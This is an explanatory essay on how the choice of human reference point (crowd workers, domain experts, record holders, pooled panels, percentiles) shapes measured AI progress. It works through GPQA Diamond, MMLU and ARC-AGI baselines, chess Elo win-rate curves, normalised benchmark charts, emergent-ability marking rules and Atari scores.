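# How the choice of human reference point shapes measured AI progress

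## What does "human level" mean, and who is measured?

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly with standard tests, called benchmarks, and often report the results relative to people. They might say that a model has reached "human level" at reading comprehension or "PhD level" in physics, or that it is "superhuman" at a game. Every such claim needs a reference point, which is the level of human performance to which the system's result is compared. This is usually a human baseline, the measured score or completion time of actual people on the same test. Those people may be crowd workers paid a few dollars an hour to answer questions online, scientists with doctorates, a world champion, or a group whose answers are pooled. The choice determines when machines appear to have overtaken people, and it affects whether earlier progress looks slow or sudden.

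GPQA Diamond, one of the most quoted science benchmarks, has more than one human level. It consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has collected human scores from the benchmark literature, lists three for this test. Highly skilled people who have or are pursuing a PhD in another field score 21.9%. Experts score 69.7% in one study and 81.2% in another. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, scored 77.3%, which is above expert level by the first study and below it by the second. OpenAI's models had passed the higher expert score by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 85%.

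The two expert figures differ because different people produced them for different purposes. The 81.2% comes from the makers of the benchmark, who also used those experts' answers to select the questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question entered Diamond only if both expert validators answered it correctly and most of the non-experts got it wrong. Applied strictly, that rule would put the experts at 100%, so the makers must have let through some questions that an expert missed. The selection still raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts'. The non-experts had advanced scientific training but scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, because the makers had kept the questions they got wrong. On the wider question set, non-experts with web access and more than half an hour per question scored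 34%, and experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect.

The 69.7% figure is less well documented. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and that o1 beat them. It adds that this does not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. It does not disclose how many experts took part, how long they had, or, more importantly, whether each kept to their own field. A blog post, *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), notes that the widely quoted figure is missing from the original GPQA preprint, and that nobody expects a biologist to do well on the physics questions. If the experts answered everything and got every question in their own third of the test right, they would have needed about 55% on the rest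 to average 69.7% overall. If they scored 81.2% in their own field, which seems more realistic, they would have needed about 64% on the rest.

Still, 69.7% may be the fairer estimate of what a fresh expert would score, because OpenAI's recruits had no part in choosing the questions. When questions are picked because one group answered them correctly, the next group will usually score lower. Sources also give different expert baselines for GPQA. OpenAI now rounds its figure to an "expert baseline of 70%", while Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, describes Diamond with the 65% and 34% from the wider set.

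### The kinds of reference point

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab sorts published human scores into four tiers (average human, skilled generalist, domain expert, top performer) and adds a "committee" version for pooled answers. Random guessing lies below all of these, and everything humanity has achieved so far lies above them. The scores here come from the Lab's collection, except those in the first and last rows.

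| Reference point | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Any test with four options per question | 25% |
| Average person | Crowd workers on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 34.5% |
| Skilled generalist | One computer science PhD student on MATH, a set of competition problems | 40% |
| Domain expert | OpenAI's recruits on GPQA Diamond | 69.7% |
| Best individual | A three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad on MATH | 90% |
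| Panel | Majority vote of five crowd workers on HellaSwag, a test of common sense | 95.6% |
| Whole human record | A mathematics problem that nobody has solved | 0% |

The steady rise from 25% to 95.6% results from the choice of examples, since the rows come from different tests. When the group put all its benchmarks on a common scale, the average human ranked above the domain expert. This happened because crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests, which people find easy and AI systems long did poorly on, while the experts had taken tests like GPQA. The group restored a sensible order by dropping 8 of its 38 benchmarks, but most of its tiers were still based on two to four scores each.

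On MMLU, crowd workers scored 34.5%, not far above guessing, while the figure for experts is 89.8%. The gap between them covers almost three quarters of the range from guessing to a perfect score. The expert figure is an estimate from "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the benchmark, and no expert actually scored it. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-4o, just below that estimate, and 90.8% for o1, just above it.

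Ordinary people do well on ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists crowd workers at 77% and a human panel at 98%. A model at 85% would beat the crowd workers but not the panel, and this time the difference isn't one of expertise. *H-ARC* (2024), the largest study of people on this benchmark, recruited 784 crowd workers for the training tasks and 948 for the evaluation tasks. Their conditions were modest, with pay of $10 each, a possible $1 bonus and three attempts per task.

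According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the 98% "human panel" score on the leaderboard came from a single person who attempted all 100 private evaluation tasks. A second tester scored 97%, and between them the two solved every task, so a panel of both would score 100%.

Pooling several people's results raises the human score. If each person solves a task with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *k* people solves it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Ten people who each solve only 30% of tasks would together solve 97% of them. Majority voting also raises scores, but by less. On yes-or-no questions, five people who are each right 80% of the time produce a majority that is right 94% of the time. Real people tend to fail on the same items, so actual gains are smaller. Even so, a leaderboard entry of "human: 100%" could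 mean either that a typical person solves every task or only that every task was solved by someone.

A test may be too easy to compare models with the highest human tiers. Specialists wrote and checked the GPQA answer key, so a panel of the right specialists should score about 100%, and even a model that knew more than they did could not beat that score. To compare AI with the best human performance, researchers need problems at or beyond the limit of human work, such as those in FrontierMath, where teams of mathematicians collectively solved 35%.

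### Percentiles, and of whom

One way to define "human level" is to place a system on the distribution of human scores. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 position paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale of this kind. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can do with their minds.) An "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th. "Superhuman" means better than everyone. A general system must meet a level's threshold on most cognitive tasks to earn that level, and the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging" as of September 2023. The paper defines these levels but does not propose a benchmark for measuring them.

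Above the lowest level, the ladder's percentiles refer only to "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the skill in question. A system's English prose, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose that one adult in a hundred can do graduate-level chemistry. The median member of that group outperforms 99.5% of all adults. A system that matches this chemist is rated only "Competent", but it would exceed the threshold for "Exceptional" if the comparison group were all adults.

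Later definitions have changed the comparison group without much notice. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same instructions and tools as the AI system, then reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties. This group is far broader than the one in the 2023 paper, although the two papers share three authors. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median human and equates this with the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues, though that level refers to the median of skilled adults. The difference between those two medians is small on everyday tasks but covers most of the scale in law or chemistry.

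Percentiles also distort the apparent pace of progress. Moving from the 99th percentile to the top may require a larger gain in ability than moving from the 50th to the 90th, even though it covers one point rather than 40. Once a system has beaten everyone in the sample, its percentile cannot rise, however much it improves. Burnell and colleagues concede that even a representative sample will miss the extremes of human ability, and that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify.

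### Three shapes of a progress curve

Disputes about the pace of AI progress are usually about the shape of a line on a chart. Acceleration means the line gets steeper, with each month adding more than the last. An inflection point is where the line stops steepening and starts to flatten, or the reverse. A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them.

GPQA Diamond has shown all of these within four years. In Epoch AI's measurements, which the 2026 blog post collects, OpenAI's models rose from 36% in March 2023 to 49% in August 2024, a gain of 13 points in 17 months. They gained 27 points in the next four months, reaching 76% in December 2024, and another 15 over the following year, reaching 91%. By September 2026, the best score recorded by the evaluation company Vals AI was 95.45%, and three developers' models were within a point of one another.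 Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it is saturated.

The chart would have seemed to show acceleration at the end of 2024 and a slowdown a year later, but nobody could have read the underlying pace from it at either time. A score at 76% cannot keep rising by seven points a month, because it would reach 100% within four months. Flattening caused by this limit is called a ceiling effect. On GPQA the ceiling may be lower than 100%, since LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. The 69.7% human bar crosses the curve where it is steepest, while the 81.2% bar crosses it where it has begun to flatten.

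### How human baselines go wrong

Many baselines rest on very few people. The two MATH scores in the table come from one person each, and the human score on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, comes from nine. Small samples make baselines less precise than readers may expect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a well-reported baseline in which 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model could therefore gain 20 points without clearly leaving expert level. Larger studies are possible, and ARC Prize tested 458 people for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles.

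The best-documented faults in human baselines come from an earlier generation of benchmarks. By 2023 language models had overtaken the human baselines on popular reading tests, and Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023) examined how those baselines were produced in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding). On SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, the best systems beat people on six. But the systems were tested on the full test sets, while the people mostly saw small samples, in one case as little as 3% of the questions. Participants' pay, where disclosed, ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. The human score was a majority vote on some tasks and an average of individual scores on another.

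Some of the answer keys were also wrong. In one item, a passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly good substitute for shampoo, but the key marks "true" for whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. A person who reads the passage properly loses the point, while a system trained on similar data can learn the labelers' quirks. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the systems had superhuman language ability, and no evidence that they lacked it. The models they studied are long obsolete, but better models don't resolve their criticism, which concerned the human side of the comparison.

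Poorly designed incentives can lower a score even when the pay is decent. ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the grid puzzles above, gave participants 90 minutes rather than a fixed number of tasks. The LessWrong post argues that the best way to earn money under that scheme was to skip anything hard. ARC Prize reports that people spent about 2.3 minutes per task on average. The post estimates the true human score at about 53%, while another forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, gives the average person 60%. The leaderboard lists 100%, because ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. Which number counts as "human level" depends on whether one wants to know how well a typical participant did at about two minutes per task or whether people can solve the puzzles at all.

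Machines often get more time and more attempts than people do, which can raise their scores. OpenAI was unusually open about this effect in its 2024 announcement of o1. On a qualifying exam for the United States mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% when the company took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. A variant of o1 entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, with 50 submissions per problem, and landed in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model passed the gold medal threshold, so a report could truthfully describe it as either an average contestant or a gold medallist.

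Researchers can also overstate human performance by counting only the people who succeeded. Suppose researchers measure human performance by hiring five people, called baseliners, to attempt a programming task. One finishes in an hour, another finishes in three hours, and the rest give up after eight. If the researchers average only the successful times, they record the task as two hours of human work, although most of the people who tried it failed. METR, an organisation that rates models by the length of the tasks they complete, takes its task times from successful attempts.

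These faults do not reliably cancel out. Low pay, short sessions and faulty answer keys make people look worse than they are, so machines appear to overtake them too early. Panels, selected questions and the omission of failures raise the human baseline, so machines appear to reach it later. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in safety testing, a poorly motivated human sample yields a low baseline, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

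In a review published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wei and colleagues examined how common these problems are. They found that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and AI. Many studies use small samples, and developers claim results "above human average" without defining whose average they mean. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, whose own scale depends on such baselines, cites this finding as a limitation of its data and adds that time limits and access to tools vary greatly between studies.

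STREAM is an attempt to fix poor documentation in company reports on whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though most of its requirements would suit any benchmark. A developer who cites a human baseline must report the number of participants, their qualifications, and the time and resources they had. For full credit, the developer must also describe how it recruited and motivated the participants, how uncertain the scores are, and how the human test differed from the machine's. A developer without a baseline must explain why and offer some other comparison. OpenAI's 2024 announcement gives the qualifications of its GPQA experts but little else on this list. STREAM governs only reporting, so a developer could meet its requirements with a bad baseline if it was fully documented.

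In the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue against testing a lone machine against a lone person, because such tests steer developers towards replacing workers. They would rather measure how much more a person achieves with an AI system than without it. They cite evidence that raising a model's solo accuracy can make the team of person and model perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the model will fail. To limit the cost of recruiting human participants, they propose keeping cheap solo benchmarks for screening, using simulated users for rapid development, and saving real participants for systems close to release.

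They grant that solo and team tests answer different questions. The solo score remains the more direct measure of what machines can do unaided, because a team's result also depends on the user's ability. But their proposal shows that nearly all the baselines above assume a human working without AI. Morris and colleagues had already raised this problem for self-driving cars, arguing that a driver with some modern safety aids is a more informative comparison than a driver with none, because that is the realistic alternative to a self-driving car.

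## Why can steady progress look sudden beside a human opponent?

Even a carefully measured human baseline can distort the apparent pace of progress, because a machine's results against a person do not rise in proportion to its ability. Chess is the clearest example, since people and programs have played each other for decades and both have ratings under the Elo system.

An Elo rating means nothing on its own. Only the difference between two ratings matters, and it predicts how the players will do against each other. For a machine playing a person, the formula is

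P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_human − R_machine) / 400))

where R_human and R_machine are the two ratings. If they are equal, the exponent is zero and the machine's chance is one half. A lead of 100 points raises it to 64%, and a lead of 200 to 76%. At 400 points the odds are ten to one, or 91%, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again. Strictly speaking, P is an expected score and not a chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a win.

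A graph of P against the rating difference is a logistic curve, a stretched S that is steepest at 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%.

### One machine, three opponents

Suppose a machine gains 50 Elo points every year and its opponent never changes. The machine's odds of winning double about every 2.4 years, but its win rate rises unevenly. The win rate grows by about 0.3 percentage points a year when it is at 1%, by about 7 points at 50%, and by 0.3 points again at 99%. Judged by win rate, the machine seems to speed up 25-fold and then stall, although it improves at the same pace throughout.

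The table shows such a machine's progress from a rating of 800, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives for a beginner. The other opponents are a good club player rated 2000 and Magnus Carlsen at his human record of 2882.

| Year | Machine's rating | Against the beginner (800) | Against the club player (2000) | Against the record (2882) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
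| 0 | 800 | 50% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 8 | 1200 | 91% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 16 | 1600 | 99% | 9% | 0.06% |
| 24 | 2000 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 32 | 2400 | over 99.9% | 91% | 6% |
| 40 | 2800 | over 99.9% | 99% | 38% |
| 48 | 3200 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 86% |

The three S-curves have the same shape. The club player's curve runs 24 years behind the beginner's because 1,200 points separate them, and the record holder's runs about 18 years behind the club player's. By year 16 the machine scores 99% against beginners, so anyone who tests it only against them will think progress is over. Anyone who tests it only against the record holder will see it score about one point in 1,600 games and may well conclude that it has made no progress, an impression that would last for decades.

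Each curve has its inflection point at 50%, where the ratings are equal. The number of years it takes to get there is the opponent's rating minus the machine's starting rating, divided by the machine's yearly gain. For these opponents, the inflection point falls in year 0, year 24 and towards the end of year 41. The machine's development doesn't change on any of these dates. Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* marks four human levels (800, 1700, 2300 and 2882) on its chart of engine ratings, and each would give the same engines a different inflection point.

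Converting the win rate P back into a rating gap, 400 × log10(P / (1 − P)), removes the distortion. A machine that scores 1% is about 800 points behind, or 16 years from parity at 50 points a year. At 10% it is 382 points behind, or less than eight years away. The rise from 1% to 10% looks small on a chart of win rates, but it closes about half of the original gap. But small win rates are hard to measure. A machine with a 1% chance of winning each game will win none of 100 games more than a third of the time.

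Ratings of human opponents can also change for administrative reasons. In 2024 FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted a proposal to raise ratings below 2000, by almost 400 points for players near 1000. If the machine's rating stayed on its old scale, it would catch up with such a player nearly eight years later than it would have under the old ratings, even though neither had played differently.

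### Horses and grandmasters

Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made a well-known argument from this effect in the short December 2025 essay "Horses". Jones wrote that engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years. For the first 120 years this made no difference to horses, and then 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared within about two decades. At 20% a decade, engines would become nine times better in 120 years but only 44% better in the two decades when the horses disappeared.

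Jones then turned to chess, where programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. Jones wrote that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later, and concluded that progress had been steady but equivalence to people had arrived suddenly. At the end of the essay, Jones hoped that people would get the two decades that horses had, but expected them to get much less, based on how fast Anthropic's model Claude was automating Jones's own job.

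The general point follows from the Elo formula, but the numbers are not quite consistent. A score of 10% corresponds to a deficit of 382 points and a score of 90% to a lead of 382, so a machine has to gain about 763 points to go from one to the other. At 50 points a year, that takes a little over 15 years. In ten years it would go only from 19% to 81%.

Engines did improve faster than 50 points a year in that decade. The longest record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which rated programs by playing them against one another until the end of 2023. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) also uses this list. The list's top rating rose by 1,942 points between 1984 and 2020, or 54 a year, so Jones's 50 is a fair long-run average. From the end of 2000 to the end of 2010, the top rating rose from 2607 to 3227, or 62 points a year. That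 620-point gain would raise a machine's expected score from 14% to 86% against an opponent rated midway between the two, which is still a smaller swing than Jones's.

Almost half of the decade's gain came in 2008, when the top rating jumped by 303 points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found this jump to be worth about four years of normal progress, in an otherwise very regular record. The program Rybka 3 arrived at the same time as faster test computers, and the average program on the list gained about 120 points. Without those 120 points, the decade's gain would be exactly 50 points a year. But there is a case for keeping them, because SSDF ran its leading programs on the same type of processor from 2001 to 2007, while the computers in shops got faster. Its list therefore probably understated progress in those years and caught up in 2008.

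Draws could account for the rest of the discrepancy. Suppose that 23% of games are drawn and that Jones's percentages refer only to the others. A machine that loses nine out of ten decisive games then scores 19% overall, and one that wins nine out of ten scores 81%. The gap between them is 500 points, which takes ten years to close at 50 points a year. If half of all games were drawn, it would take six years. But if the essay's 90% literally means 90% of all games, draws make the discrepancy larger. A player with 90 wins, 8 draws and 2 losses scores 94%, which requires a 478-point lead, and the full reversal would take 19 years.

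The way draws are counted affects the ratings of modern engines even more, because these engines are hard to beat. In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Schröder recalculated a rating list using only decisive games, and the program Stockfish 13 was rated 4098. SSDF had rated it 3578, though against different opponents.

The starting date is a more serious problem, because grandmasters were not winning 90% of their games against the best programs in 2000. A player would have needed a rating of about 2990 to do that against an opponent rated 2607, and nobody has ever been rated that high. In the Harvard Cup, an American series of contests between strong players and programs, the human side's share of the points fell from 84% in 1989 to 65% by 1995. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and in July 2000 the program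 Deep Junior scored 4½ points out of 9 against a field of grandmasters in Dortmund.

Sonas (2003), in *Are chess computers improving faster than grandmasters?*, estimated that top grandmasters led computers by about 300 rating points in the early 1990s, which corresponds to a score of 85 to 15. By 2003 the gap had vanished. Top grandmasters would therefore have scored 90% around 1990 or earlier. The SSDF leader of 2010 would have been expected to score about 90% against a player with Kasparov's best rating, 2851. For the best players, the reversal took about 20 years, roughly twice as long as Jones allows.

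### Why the rating lists and the matches disagree

At the 62 points a year suggested by the engine lists, the reversal would have taken 12 years, but it took 20. Sonas calculated how well leading programs had performed in 742 games against rated people over 15 years, and found a gain of only about 30 points a year. He suggests that people were improving too, which a comparison between the two sides would not show.

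The lists may also have exaggerated the engines' gains. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a post on a computer chess forum, argued that programs of the time shared the same strengths, such as short-range tactics, and the same weaknesses, such as strategy. A program that calculated a bit further could regularly beat a similar program, but the same improvement helped it less against a person, whose play differed in more ways. If so, the lists rated the top programs too high and the bottom ones too low. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, SSDF lowered all its ratings by 100 points in 2000 because those at the top were too high compared with people's. If programs gain 50 points a year, this change means they reach a given human rating two years later, but it leaves the gaps between programs as exaggerated as before.

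Sonas's article also shows how wrong a forecast can be near parity. He noted that the last seven events between computers and players rated above 2700 had all ended in ties, and that neither side had won a match in five years. He saw no sign that either would pull ahead and thought they might still be evenly matched ten years later. But the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005, only two years after he wrote. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost a match to Deep Fritz 4–2 without winning a game.

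The deadlock is also hard to explain with the simple model, in which the score should change fastest when the opponents are evenly matched. Against an unchanging opponent, gaining 50 rating points a year for five years would raise a score of 50% to 81%. Small samples partly explain the deadlock. If half the games in a six-game match are drawn, the standard error of the score is about 14 percentage points, so luck can easily hide two years of progress. The human players had also adapted. Before Kramnik's drawn match with Deep Fritz in 2002, the organisers gave him a copy of the program to practise against for several months. Meanwhile, the programs' results kept improving against players rated below 2550, so in 2003 the answer to whether the programs were still improving depended on their opponents.

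Ratings based only on games between engines also depend on the opponents and the games played. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 for one variant of chess with rearranged starting positions and at 3829 for another. The 264-point difference is equal to more than five years of progress at Jones's rate. On the SSDF list, growth slowed to 35 points a year between 2010 and 2020, and the top rating rose by only 13 points in the next three years.

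Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, gives a reason to expect such a slowdown. He believes that chess is a draw with best play, so a strong enough engine can always hold the draw, and even a stronger opponent can't gain points from it. If he is right about that, there would be a ceiling effect even without human players. His limit of 4000 is a guess, and the exact figure would depend on the rating list.

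### When the crossing is what matters

Steady progress can still have real consequences that are more abrupt than the S-curve itself, because many decisions depend on who is better and hardly at all on the margin. A player who wants a second opinion on a difficult position will ask a human coach until an engine is stronger than the coach, and then switch to the engine. This switch can happen when the engines' win rate passes 50%, even though the rate takes 15 years to climb from 10% to 90%.

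Prices can have the same effect. The newsletter essay *You are not a horse* points out that if AI were a perfect substitute for human labour, any cost advantage would lead employers to use AI for everything. Horses were close to this case, because people kept most of them only to pull things. Once an engine could pull more cheaply, there was little reason to keep a horse, even if that engine was only slightly better than the one before. The essay's objection is that extending this argument to people depends entirely on the assumption of perfect substitution.

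Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* raises a related objection, arguing that firms buy bundles of tasks rather than isolated ones, and that an employee may also exercise authority and settle conflicts. The effect on the job depends on whether the firm can separate a task from the rest at low cost. If it can, machines will take over the job piece by piece, at a different date for each task. In a hypothetical job with three equal tasks, as far apart in difficulty as the three chess opponents above, the machine's average score would take about 47 years to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with 15 years for any one task.

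If the firm cannot separate the tasks, the effect comes later but may be just as sudden as it was for horses. The employee stays until the machine can do the last essential task, and then the whole job is at risk. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, the economist Benjamin Jones argues that machines never reach that point, because automation always creates bottlenecks that only people can solve. He bases this on the history of earlier innovations. Those machines could each do only a few things, so their history is reasonable evidence about similar machines but weaker evidence about ones that might do most things.

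*The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (2026) takes a middle position. It predicts that in the short to medium run, occupations that can use AI as a complement, such as software engineering, will fare like coal, for which demand can grow as the machines that use it improve. Over longer periods, machines could replace any particular bundle of tasks, as they replaced horses. This seems the most plausible of these views, but it leaves open how long the first phase lasts. That depends on the pace of progress and the variety of tasks in a job. If the machine in the three-task example gained 200 points a year instead of 50, its 47 years would shrink to 12.

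## When does scoring against humans bend a curve?

Most benchmarks have no opponent, so the S-shaped win rate of a chess match does not arise. Researchers give machines and people the same questions, then rescale the machine's score so that human performance becomes a round number. The best-known chart of this kind comes from Douwe Kiela and colleagues, who drew it in 2021 and updated it two years later in Contextual AI's *Plotting progress in AI*. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) reprints it with results from 1998 to 2023. The rescaling amounts to

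normalised score = 100 × (score − start) / (human − start)

where "start" is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The first model gets 0 and people get 100. The published charts put people at 0 and the first model at −1 or −100, but this changes only the labels on the axis.

The formula cannot make a curve accelerate or flatten. It subtracts one fixed number from each score and divides by another, so it can move or stretch the curve but leaves every bend at the same date. For example, if a developer releases one model a year and compares them all with an expert who scores 90% and an average person who scores 70%, the rescaled curve bends in the same years as the raw scores.

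| Year | Accuracy | Error rate | Against the expert | Against the average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 67 | 200 |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 117 | 350 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 125 | 375 |

The models pass the average person within a year and match the expert in year 2. The line scored against the average person is three times as steep throughout, because that person started only 10 points ahead of the first model, while the expert started 30 points ahead. But both lines flatten in the same way, with each year's gain half the size of the last. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which is a score of 133 on the expert's scale and 400 on the average person's. Meanwhile, the error rate halves every year without slowing.

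A normalised score of 375 means that the models have improved by 3.75 times the gap between the first model and the average person. It is easy to misread as "almost four times human level", but the models' accuracy is only 1.4 times the average person's.

The first model's score affects the steepness of the curve as much as the human score does. If people score 90%, a ten-point gain becomes 33 points on the normalised scale when the first model scored 60%, and 100 when it scored 80%. A benchmark that starts with a strong model will therefore show steeper progress than one that starts with a weak model. Kiela and colleagues compare slopes across benchmarks and find, for example, slightly less steep curves on the harder language tests that followed GLUE and SuperGLUE. These slopes show how fast models closed each initial gap, not how fast they improved. The formula also fails if the first model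 beats people, because the denominator is then negative and gains appear as declines. Kiela and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the absolute size of the gap.

### Ceilings and wrong answer keys

The flattening in the table is a ceiling effect. In 2017 one commentator mistook a similar effect for slowing progress in image recognition, because accuracy in the ImageNet competition was levelling off, and then published a correction. On a logarithmic scale of error rates, where each halving counts as an equal step, ImageNet results improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

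Error rates are not necessarily the better scale, because halving errors from 40% to 20% may not take the same added ability as halving them from 2% to 1%. But anyone who reports that accuracy gains slow near the ceiling should check whether errors are also falling by smaller proportions.

Wrong answer keys can make that check fail. Suppose the key is wrong for 8% of questions, as it may be on GPQA Diamond, and the models get no credit on those. The five models in the table would score 55%, 74%, 83%, 87% and 90%. Their measured error rate could never drop below 8%, so it would fall by 41% in the first year but only 18% in the last, even though their true error rate halved every year.

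If researchers score the expert with the same faulty answer key, the models still overtake the expert in year 2, because the expert's score also drops, to 83%. If they instead compare the models with the expert's true accuracy of 90%, even the last model falls just short, at 89.7%.

### All-or-nothing marking

Some marking rules do the opposite and make slowing progress look as if it is accelerating. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets credit only if all ten are right, and the accuracies in the table are each model's chance of getting any one step right. The models would then solve 0.6%, 11%, 35%, 60% and 78% of tasks. Their yearly gains would be 10, 24, 25 and 18 points, so progress would seem to speed up until year 3. An expert who gets 90% of steps right would solve 35% of tasks, so the models would again match the expert in year 2.

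*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about reports that language models suddenly acquire certain abilities once they are large enough. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two marking rules. One gives credit only for an exactly correct string of text, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. When they marked GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many edits separated each answer from the correct one, the jumps became smooth improvements. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing strict marking rules. Their charts plot scores against model size, but the same arithmetic applies when scores are plotted against dates.

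Researchers who replied accept much of this but dispute how far it goes. Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper that popularised the term "emergent abilities", objected that people often care about exact matches, because a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against models' error in predicting their training text. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until that error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

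In a 2024 follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong option. The marking rule therefore explains many sudden jumps, though probably not all. Some of the jumps it explains still matter to users, because a program that is 90% correct may be useless to them.

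### Averaging over different people

Normalisation can bend a curve when researchers average several tasks. A task on which the human score is close to the starting point has a small denominator, so each point gained on it adds more to the average. In the example below, models improve quickly and then slowly on task A, and slowly and then quickly on task B. Experts score 90% on both tasks, and average people score 70%. The last two columns differ only in which group took which test.

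| Year | Task A | Task B | Mean with experts on A, average people on B | Mean with average people on A, experts on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 62% | 43 | 103 |
| 2 | 90% | 66% | 80 | 160 |
| 3 | 95% | 74% | 128 | 198 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 90% | 213 | 238 |

Both columns come from the same models, but progress appears to speed up with experts on A, where the gain in the last year is about twice that in the first, and to slow down with experts on B, where it is well under half. Published human scores come from mixed groups of this kind.

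Some researchers also cap each task's score at human level before averaging, so that one very high score cannot offset failures on other tasks. With a cap of 100, the accelerating column would read 0, 43, 80, 100 and 100. Progress would seem to have stopped in the year when the models gained most on task B.

### Atari games, where there is no ceiling

Researchers have long used Atari 2600 console games to test agents that learn by trial and error. Most of these games have no practical maximum score, so the distortion is in the opposite direction. The usual scale puts random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%, and good agents have scored far above 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) compares the tester, whom it describes as a beginner, with the human world records. On this scale, the median world record was 4,400% and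 the mean was 99,300%.

Rainbow, the leading agent at the time, had a median of 200% on that scale and so looked twice as good as people. When the records counted as 100%, its median was only 4.2%, and it beat 2 of 58.

Within a single game, switching from the tester to the record holder only changes the units, but the choice of reference can distort the mean across games. A mean of 99,300% over 58 games adds up to about 5.8 million percentage points, and the lower half of the games can contribute no more than about 2% of that. A rising mean may therefore reflect progress on a handful of games in which the tester did poorly. Toromanoff and colleagues preferred the median for this reason, and in their means they capped scores at 200% of the record for games that an agent can play forever.

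The time limit also affects scores. In easy games such as Atlantis, an agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to how long it plays, and an agent given 30 minutes scores about six times as much as an equally good one given five. The limit can also work against agents, because people set the human records over several hours. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and lifted a 30-minute limit, it beat three records instead of one. Its median score rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%, so the limit explains little of the shortfall.

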